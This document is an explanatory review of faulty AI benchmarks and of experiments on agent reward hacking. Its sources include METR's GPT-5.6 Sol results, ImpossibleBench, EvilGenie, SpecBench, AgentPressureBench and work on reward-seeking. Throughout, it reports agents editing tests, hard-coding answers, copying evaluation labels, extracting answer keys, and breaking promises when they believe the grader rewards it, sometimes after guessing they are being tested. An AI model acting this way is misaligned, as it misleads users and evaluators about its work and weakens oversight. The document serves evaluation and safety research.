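The benchmark's developers corrected Opus 4.5's score by regrading eight tasks after reading its answers. Other models may have lost points to the same faults, so Opus 4.5's 95% is not directly comparable with older results. An Anthropic researcher had found the errors and the developers checked them, but companies have more reason to look for faults that lower their own models' scores than for faults that raise them.

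Better agents also make such errors easier to see. When the developers created CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and few people would have looked at a handful of bad tasks among so many failures. If 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, they make up an eighth of the failures of an agent that scores 20%, but two thirds of the failures of one that scores 85%. This helps explain why OpenAI found so many flawed tests among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models kept failing.

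Anthropic reports that METR found several tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions told agents to reach a stated score but the grader required them to exceed it. Claude models followed the instructions and lost credit, while models that ignored the target and kept going did better. As in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, the code did not match the written specification.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR report that a scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. The bug was in HCAST, the collection that supplies many of METR's tasks, and may or may not be the same fault.

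When METR revised its benchmark in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definition of 40 more, which together make up about a third of the original tasks. The changes generally dealt with confusing descriptions, tasks that were easy to hack, and scoring errors (METR, 2026).

The new version raised GPT-5's result by 55% and lowered that of one early GPT-4 model by 57%. For models released since 2023, it also shortened the estimated time for the length of task AI systems can handle to double, from 165 to 131 days. But METR added 73 tasks at the same time, so the repairs alone may have had a much smaller effect.

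### What logs reveal about a score

A log records what an agent received, what it did and how the evaluator graded it. Reading logs can show whether an agent passed by solving the task and whether a failure was the agent's fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from other evaluators.

Some of those reports come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Kirgis and colleagues cite its findings that agents in cybersecurity tests looked up the answers in online blogs and exploited bugs in the scoring. In its background page on the subject, CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the agent understood that intent. This definition suits measurement, because a pass that violates the evaluator's intent is just as misleading when the agent honestly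 misunderstood the task as when it used a trick.

According to the same page, some agents working on SWE-bench Verified found information about later versions of the code in the project's history. The page also cites an experiment in which Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers are available, and performance fell by about 15%.

Logs can also explain SWE-bench Pro's puzzlingly high scores. Rogero describes a review of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out. If that is roughly right, a model could pass many broken tasks by copying the patch that their tests were written to accept. However, the figure relies on a model's judgement, and it is not always easy to tell whether an agent derived a fix or found it.

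Failures can be equally misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found that models sometimes refuse a task or stop working on it without explanation, and that evaluations count both as failures. The task was not done in either case, but a refusal does not show that the model lacks the ability to do it, and ability is what a test of dangerous capabilities is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues also report that errors in using tools account for more than half of the failed tasks in some evaluations.

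Their own case study uses the airline section of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, consults a database and follows a written policy. They began with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models read the logs without seeing the original grades and judged whether each run deserved to pass. The researchers then checked every question by hand.

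An audit of 50 tasks found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent was told to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When passing a task meant succeeding five times out of five, 13 agents passed an average of 20.8% of the full set and 40.0% of the remaining 25 tasks.

The rate on the excluded tasks was therefore only about 1.6%. The increase alone is weak evidence, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail will raise any average. The case for excluding the tasks rests on the manual checks, which give a specific reason for each one. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, this search was better suited to finding false fails than false passes.

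Even a corrected score did not show how often an agent gives in when a customer pushes it to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which this happens and found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models had similar scores on the benchmark, so an airline choosing between them by score would have missed this difference.

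Counting suspicious behaviour is not enough to correct a score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend first checking whether the behaviour occurred in passing or failing runs. Rogero gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of web research. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the answer key, of which only two succeeded. All 18 are evidence of how the model behaves, but at most two could have raised its score by this route.

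There are good objections to relying on logs. A well-built benchmark would need less checking, and reading million-word logs is expensive. Language models usually do the reading, and they can make mistakes, so the log review may be faulty just as the evaluator may be. Kirgis and colleagues reply that designers can't anticipate every shortcut and that recognising a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task.

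Their reply is convincing for well-defined questions, such as whether an agent opened the answer file. It is weaker for questions about motive. METR, for example, had difficulty separating the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Anyone reading a log also needs the full context, because without the agent's instructions they can't tell a forbidden shortcut from a permitted one. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a check on a cybersecurity benchmark in which the analysts recorded what tools the agents had and whether anyone had told them they were being evaluated.

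### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators who find cheating still have to decide how to score it. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, which several people review before METR fits a curve relating success to task length. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

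METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The evaluation result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
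| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. METR had measured a doubling every 89 days for models since 2024, and at that pace the gap equals more than a year of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest would put it far ahead of both.

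Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the task within the rules. This probably understates what the model could do, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success treats having access to the answer as doing the work. Leaving out the runs with cheating assumes that they resemble the others, and it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

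The problem is worse because only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's benchmark take a person eight hours or more, so changing a few verdicts on these tasks can shift the curve a lot. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Its usual method also depends on detecting the cheating, because each missed case counts as a success and raises the estimate.

METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but this independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own results.

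OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and that readers should not treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### The cost of optimising against these scores

A faulty benchmark wastes the most effort when developers use it to decide what to work on. Suppose honest work never passes the 82 flawed tasks among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. An agent that already scores 80% could then gain at most 3.6 points by programming better. It could gain the other 16.4 points only by guessing or remembering details missing from the task.

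This is an extreme assumption, because some correct solutions will pass a flawed test. But leading models had already scored above 80% when Anthropic described the benchmark, and OpenAI found that several could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. A team comparing two training methods at scores that high might well choose the one whose model had memorised more fixes.

False fails can also misdirect effort. A team that took Opus 4.5's original 42% on CORE-Bench as a measure of the model might have tried to train a skill the model already had. Most of the missing points would have come from changing the scaffold, and most of the rest from fixing the grader.

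Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that companies choose coding tools by the same scores that laboratories use to promote them. He argues that every leaderboard should publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

Changing the benchmark can change which coding agent ranks first. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Some of the change in scores may come from differences between the two benchmarks' tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

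Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, far more tasks than OpenAI had judged broken. In a sample of 100 tasks from the new version, Rajan still found 23 that accepted a wrong patch. None of these audits estimates how many hours developers had already spent trying to improve the faulty scores.

### Why averaging the audit rates would mislead

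These audits and the several others that Rajan lists count different things, so their results can't simply be combined into a single estimate of how often evaluators are wrong. BenchJack, for example, reports 219 flaws across ten benchmarks, and a single task can have several flaws. Rajan's list includes 323 hackable tasks among 1,968 terminal tasks and a study that flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks.

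Two audits of the same benchmark can report very different error rates. Rajan attacked DeepSWE and got wrong patches accepted on 9 of its 112 tasks (8.0%). Of the 1,344 passing patches from the five leading models that Rajan could check, only 12 (0.9%) were wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE runs it examined. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps the tests that the official solution passes. Rajan counts a patch as wrong only if it behaves differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews agree that the difference is an error. The audits also used different models and runs, so averaging 0.9% and 43.5% would not give a meaningful error rate.

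False passes and false fails can also cancel out in the score. By the earlier formula, if an evaluator passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an agent with a true success rate of 50% gets a measured rate of 50%. The evaluator looks accurate at that point, but it would hide 40% of any improvement.

The audited benchmarks are also not a random sample. Most are coding benchmarks, and auditors have reason to choose popular or already suspect ones. Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades outputs such as fitted parameters and proofs, did much better under attack. An agent given an hour per task, and told not to read the tests or tamper with the grading, failed to get a wrong answer accepted on any of the 61 tasks it finished.

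Yet Rajan found faults there too with a different method, damaging correct outputs from 40 of the tasks in known ways and submitting them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table that was missing the locations of the optimum.

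## Experiments that give agents faulty or misleading tests

Experimenters can build a fault into the tests on purpose, so they know exactly where it is, unlike auditors, who look for unintended faults. They can then keep the fault the same while they change the prompt, the agent's access to the tests or the way a run ends, and see what difference each change makes.

The results still need interpreting, because an agent may pass a faulty test in good faith or because it suspects an experiment.

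### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks so that correct code fails. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of algorithmic programming problems. Each task has a one-off version, in which a single expected value is wrong (for example, 3 instead of 2), and a conflicting version, in which the tests require both the right value and a wrong one. The tests in the conflicting version therefore contradict each other as well as the task description.

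Agents could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions and learned after each one which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, so an agent's cheating rate is its pass rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Agents cheated much less on the single-file LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, possibly because even a shortcut requires some understanding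 of the program.

The agents used four methods to pass: editing the tests, writing special cases for them, changing how the program's results compare with other values, and keeping a hidden record so that the same input gives different answers. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their passes.

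Some agents may have passed the altered tests without cheating. Zhong and colleagues checked that the original fix and an empty patch both fail the altered SWE-bench tests, and they removed the alterations that did not meet this condition (8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones). They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. Even on SWE-bench, a different honest patch might still pass. In one of the paper's examples, a test requires an error message to contain the name of a missing attribute, and an added line requires it to contain the name of the property that tried to access the attribute. A message that mentions both names would satisfy both requirements, and some developers would find it helpful. Such tasks are probably rare, because agents that could not see the tests passed almost none of them.

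An agent can also mistake a wrong test for a clarification of the task. One Django task asks the agent to replace outdated option names, but the altered test expects the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility. A model monitoring for cheating accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Opus 4.1 misunderstood the task or made up an excuse. Monitoring models caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where such explanations are easier to find.

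Honest mistakes are a less plausible explanation for passes on the conflicting tasks, where the tests usually rule out any consistent behaviour. GPT-5's 54% on these tasks is therefore better evidence of cheating than its 76% on the tasks with a single wrong value. The 22-point difference can't all be attributed to honest mistakes, though, because a trick can also satisfy one wrong value more easily than two contradictory values.

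### Clearer instructions, locked tests and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest prompt told the agent to implement the description and pass all the tests. Doing both is impossible, so an agent that passed the tests was following half of its instructions. The next prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the problems. That instruction was therefore not the main cause of the cheating, although an agent may assume without being told that developers want their tests to pass.

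The strictest prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test and not to shape the code to pass it. With this prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1%, from as high as 92% with looser wording, and o3's fell to 33%. Performance on the original problems did not differ significantly between prompts. GPT-5 seems to have cheated because the looser prompts didn't make clear which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

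The same explanation fits SWE-bench less well. Replacing a looser prompt with the strict one reduced GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks only from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Many of these agents edited tests after being explicitly told not to, although an agent working across many files may miss the contradiction.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. The agents could no longer see what to cheat on, so the drop in cheating doesn't show that they became more honest. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them and preserved legitimate performance. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. The other three methods of cheating still worked.

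In the standard set-up, agents were told to stop but had no way to end the run. They had to complete a fixed number of turns and received more feedback after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a person and ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original tasks.

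Giving these two models a reporting channel reduced their cheating by roughly four fifths. Opus 4.1 changed much less. A reporting channel is worth adding, but its benefit depends on the model, so a team would have to test it on the one it uses.

The feedback itself had a smaller effect. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate across all the models from 33% to 38%, and the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

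### Visible tests that cover too little

Other experiments give the agent correct but incomplete tests and compare its results on them with its results on held-out tests.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. The agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, all of which it could edit. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent. Each run lasted at most ten minutes. Language models, the held-out tests and a check for edited files flagged suspicious runs, which a person then reviewed.

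Some of the problems had faulty evaluators of their own. In nine, the checker accepted only one of several valid answers or used test cases that broke the problem's rules. For a certain input, one problem allows any of a huge number of pairs, but the checker accepted only (20250126, 1), which an agent could hardly produce without looking it up.

| Runs showing each behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
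|---|---|---|---|
| 145 sound problems: hard-coded test answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 145 sound problems: edited the tests | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 145 sound problems: partial rule of thumb | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 9 faulty problems: hard-coded test answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 faulty problems: partial rule of thumb | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Agents hard-coded answers in a third of the runs on faulty problems and in fewer than 1% of the runs on sound ones. The agents had the same files and permissions in both cases, so opportunity alone does not explain the difference. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers identified two of the nine faulty problems while reading the runs, and they would have been more likely to notice problems that had led to cheating.

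The rules of thumb are harder to classify. In one example, Claude Code solved small inputs by trying every possibility and printed 0 for large ones, reasoning that most large test cases probably had that answer. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking. Most programs that used rules of thumb failed even the visible tests, so they may have been the best the agent could manage in ten minutes.

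EvilGenie also shows that held-out tests can be unreliable at detecting cheating. On the sound problems, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Reviewers judged four of these to be legitimate attempts that were too slow or had missed an unusual case. Two had hard-coded answers and three used a rule of thumb. The held-out tests also missed some bad programs, including three that used rules of thumb and passed every test because the problem's test cases were not varied enough. Each of the legitimate programs failed only one held-out test, so the number of failed tests may be more informative than whether a program failed any.

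Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, rely on the held-out gap much more heavily. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for a data format, which takes about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

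gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on the method used to search for better versions of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

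Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests require nothing new, since the specification says that the features must work together, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. This shows that the agents' programs fall short of the specification, but not that the agents were aiming at the tests.

Ordinary mistakes can produce a large gap. Suppose every feature passes its own tests, but any two features have a 3% chance of failing when a test combines them, independently of other pairs. A test with five features involves ten pairs, so it passes with a probability of 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. A program with no shortcuts would then have a gap of about 26 points. The gap would also grow with the number of features, as it does in SpecBench.

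In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which also suggests a lack of skill. By contrast, stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, where passing usually requires a deliberate trick. However, some SpecBench programs were plainly built for the tests. One "compiler" was 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table. The average gap combines such cases with programs whose parts don't work together. It is therefore a good measure of how far the visible score overstates a program's quality, which buyers need to know, but a poor measure of cheating.

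### A public score with the answers in reach

When an agent trains a machine-learning model, the test is often a file of examples with their correct answers, or labels. If this file is in the agent's workspace, the agent can raise its score without improving the model.

*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) begins with a small task based on census data. The agent had 600 examples for training and 200 labelled examples that determined its public score, and the researchers kept another 200 hidden for a private score. After each round, the agent received a message with its public score and a request to improve it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used the public labels as a shortcut in all ten runs. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on the hidden examples stayed near 81%.

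AgentPressureBench draws on 34 data-science competitions involving tables, text or images. Thirteen models each completed three runs of every task, with up to 30 rounds per run. GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had exploited the labels in a given round, and one such round was enough for the run to count as exploitative.

The abstract reports 403 exploitative runs out of 1,326 (30%), but the conclusion gives 462. The lower number fits the other results better. At exploitation rates of 61.0% and 27.3%, GPT and Claude models account for about 388 exploitative runs, and the other models rarely exploited anything, according to the paper. The true number may be somewhat higher than 403, because the judge missed 15 cases and raised two false alarms in 214 rounds that people also labelled.

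GPT models mostly copied the labels into their answers, while Claude models more often trained on them. Models with better private scores also exploited the labels more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. GPT-5.4 exploited them in 97.1% of its runs.

The messages in these runs were harsh, with demands such as "This still is not enough!!!". Chen and colleagues varied the tone on three tasks with four agents, giving 12 runs per setting. By the fifth round, agents had exploited the labels in three runs with friendly messages, nine with the usual harsh ones and five with abusive ones. Exploitation therefore did not simply increase with pressure, though 12 runs per setting are too few to show much about how the two are related.

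The default prompt also did not make clear that the labels were off limits. A data scientist would know that training on evaluation labels makes the score meaningless, but an agent told to raise that score could argue that it was doing what the user had asked. All 12 runs exploited the labels under the default prompt. Nine of 12 still did when the prompt described the labels as part of a held-out test, and only one did when the prompt explicitly forbade using them for training, tuning or prediction.

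In one transcript under the milder wording, Claude Opus 4.6 reread the prompt, decided not to train on the labels, and copied them into its answers instead. In another, under the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a shortcut, reread the instruction and dropped the idea. As in ImpossibleBench, much of the behaviour depended on how clearly the prompt ruled it out. The original runs are still a concern, because users won't forbid a shortcut they haven't thought of.

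An agent may also be able to edit the code that computes the score. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) compared the score reported by the agent's copy of this code with a reference score from a protected copy. They used three tasks (credit risk, image recognition and sentence sentiment) and two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen.

The first experiment used scripted attacks under four sets of rules. With no protection, an attack could change the evaluator and read the test data during training. Protecting the evaluator stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the leak. Each result held in all 120 runs for each model. Stopping both the tampering and the leak required both protections.

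Agents given ordinary instructions to improve the score tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half their runs and never read the test data during training. Protecting the evaluator prevented these attempts from affecting the score. The 50% rate is weak evidence of intent, because any change to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, and a small model may edit the wrong file by accident. Atinafu and Cohen also pooled two agent designs in equal numbers, so a rate of one half for each model could mean that one design almost always edited the script and the other almost never did.

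In their control runs, the agent changed nothing, but with no protection the reported and reference scores still disagreed in seven of 120 TinyLlama runs and four of 120 Qwen runs. A mismatch between the two scores is therefore not enough evidence of interference. The researchers had no false alarms because they classed these runs as inconclusive when neither the evaluator's code nor the file-access log showed interference.

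In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison for agents that carry out research tasks. They rerun each submission on held-out data and flag a large gap between that score and the one the agent saw. But some exploits pass this check. For example, a method that exploits a badly chosen metric may score just as well on new data. They therefore also examine how the submission obtained its score.

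### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In all these experiments, a high score is at least part of what the user appears to want. An agent that cares only about the score can therefore submit the same code as one that thinks passing tests is the best way to help. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the score conflict with the request and see which one the agent follows.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, changed what a model believed about its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which such beliefs affect a model's behaviour. The researchers continued training the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards. The documents never describe how AI models respond,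 so the model can't copy a response from them.

The simplest version of the experiment cannot show whether a model is pursuing reward. Suppose the documents say that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the model starts to write them. It may be pursuing the reward, or it may have concluded that users like list comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that EU law preferred list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must agree with EU law, and started to write them.

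Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants list comprehensions and users want ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. In both cases, the task and its instructions stay the same. If G is the grader, D the other party, f a feature such as list comprehensions and ¬f its alternative, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D wants ¬f − rate of f when G wants ¬f and D wants f.

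If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the users and about zero for one that ignored both. When averaging over several features, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't fall or rise much further.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had each trained to please a known party. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 points on short Python tasks. The method also identified the other two models' targets on these tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader, which is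 plausible, but it means the sign of a small gap is not very reliable.

The main subjects were intermediate versions of o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the coding work without it. The documents describe the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having conflicting preferences, one for honesty and the other for completing the task.

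| Belief given to the model | Early version breaks promise | Late version breaks promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both conditions. If it had been following the leadership, the two rates would have been reversed. A second task, in which the model has to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar result. The gap was smaller in the early version, which suggests that training increased the tendency to follow the grader.

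The late version already broke its promise about as often before it had learned anything from the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made an honest model dishonest. The large change came in the other condition, when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This good behaviour is worrying because it could disappear if the model decided that nobody was grading honesty.

The experiment distinguishes a model pursuing the score from one pursuing the request better than a count of passed tests can, but it has limits. The documents about honesty describe situations much like the promise task, so the model may rely on them more there than in unfamiliar work. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The late version's behaviour doesn't show what OpenAI's released models do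 after safety training.

Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) notes that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader will reward. The cheating in ImpossibleBench could be of this kind. The two are related, however, since a model that another group had trained to reward-hack had a mean grader gap of 86 points on one feature, compared with 33 for the original model.

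### When a model suspects an experiment

Højmark and colleagues used training documents partly because models distrust what they read in a prompt. When a prompt stated that the grader and the users wanted different things, some models recognised that they were being tested. One sided with the users, which looked helpful, but its stated reason was that the real graders would reward this.

Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In one transcript of the promise task, the late version of o3 considered whether it was in an honesty evaluation, decided that the grader probably just ran unit tests, and broke its promise. The researchers chose these transcripts as striking examples, so they show that both reactions occur, but not how common each is.

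The other experiments may have the same problem. A model could recognise ImpossibleBench as an experiment because its tasks come from public benchmarks and two tests that require opposite results look artificial. A model that identifies a task as a likely experiment might report the contradiction if its honesty seems to be under evaluation, or exploit it if only the score seems to count. The measured cheating rates could therefore be higher or lower than those in ordinary use. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between runs with and without a way to stop, are more reliable as long as the change doesn't itself reveal the experiment. An option to flag a flawed task may reveal it by suggesting that some tasks are flawed.

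### Time and tokens spent

A cheating rate of zero can hide a lot of wasted effort, because an agent scores zero whether it reports an impossible task at once or keeps trying honest solutions until it runs out of turns. Zhong and colleagues and Gabor and colleagues report how agents passed the tests, but not how much time or how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) the agents used. Højmark and colleagues also measure only behaviour, not effort.

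The limits on each run also keep the wasted effort small. EvilGenie allows ten minutes and ImpossibleBench at most 50 turns, whereas the ExploitGym agents worked for days because of a mistaken belief about their evaluator. Short runs can show that an agent tries to game the tests when honest work fails, but not how long it would keep trying.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring misdirected effort because they recorded the gap at each step of the search for a better program. More steps did not reliably close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, it started fairly small and grew later in the search, so some of the extra computation went into raising a visible score that was becoming less informative.

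Chen and colleagues report that their experiments used about 7.45 billion input tokens and 134 million output tokens and cost at least $18,600, or roughly $14 for each of the 1,326 main runs. They do not give separate figures for rounds with and without exploitation. Their results suggest that exploitation can save computation, because many GPT runs copied the labels, reached a perfect public score and stopped. Only 6.8% of the GPT runs that exploited the labels continued to the round limit, compared with 33.1% for Claude. On a task of locating characters in old Japanese texts, one agent quickly reached a public score of 1.00 but had a private score of 0.00.

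Atinafu and Cohen measured how much protection slows the runs. Locking the evaluator added about 25–31% to the median running time with ordinary agents. With both protections on, the control runs took only about 2% longer. They attribute the difference to the agents' repeated edits and evaluations, which led to more trusted checks.

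## Experiments that train models on faulty rewards

The agents in the experiments on misleading tests kept the same parameters, so their behaviour doesn't show what a faulty score does to a model that learns from it. To find out, researchers train a model on a reward with a known fault and regularly score its outputs with a second, trusted check that plays no part in training. If both scores rise together, the fault has done little harm. If the reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls, the model is learning to exploit the fault instead of learning the task. Many teams also train an identical model on a correct reward, because the trusted score can stall for other reasons.

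These experiments need tasks with a trusted check, so most of the evidence comes from arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs. Such tasks are much easier to grade than most of the work people want agents to do.

### Sudden shifts as agents get larger

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt applied this design to simulated control problems. They built nine faulty rewards across four environments, with three kinds of error. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative weights, such as too much weight on short commutes compared with smooth, fuel-saving driving. An ontological error uses the wrong quantity to represent the right goal, such as average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as only the highway.

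The researchers trained agents on each faulty reward, scored them on the true one, and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing the size of the neural network. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. One agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, because merging slows the many cars already on the highway. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, since the stopped car never arrived.

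A trial with a small agent would have suggested that this reward was safe. Nearly all the later experiments on language models use small models, so their results could mislead in the same way.

### Errors that fall at random

In theory, if correct answers pass more often than incorrect ones, random errors only slow learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how much it matters which errors occur together. They trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small open model, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. Because GRPO compares several programs for the same problem, an error can affect one test result, all of one program's results, or the whole group of programs.

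| Reward during training | Best score on 90 other problems |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.487 |
| Correct test results | 0.900 |
| 10% of groups flipped | 0.891 |
| 10% of programs flipped | 0.864 |
| 10% of single test results flipped | 0.854 |
| Results predicted by a 30B model | 0.871 |
| Results predicted by a 4B model | 0.704 |

Flipping the results of every program in a group makes its best programs look worst and reverses that group's update, but the updates from other groups outweigh it. If a share p of the groups is flipped, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, which is 80% of its size at p = 10% and 20% at p = 40%. Flipping the results of single programs distorts the comparisons inside many more groups. If each program has a 10% chance of being flipped, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one flipped program.

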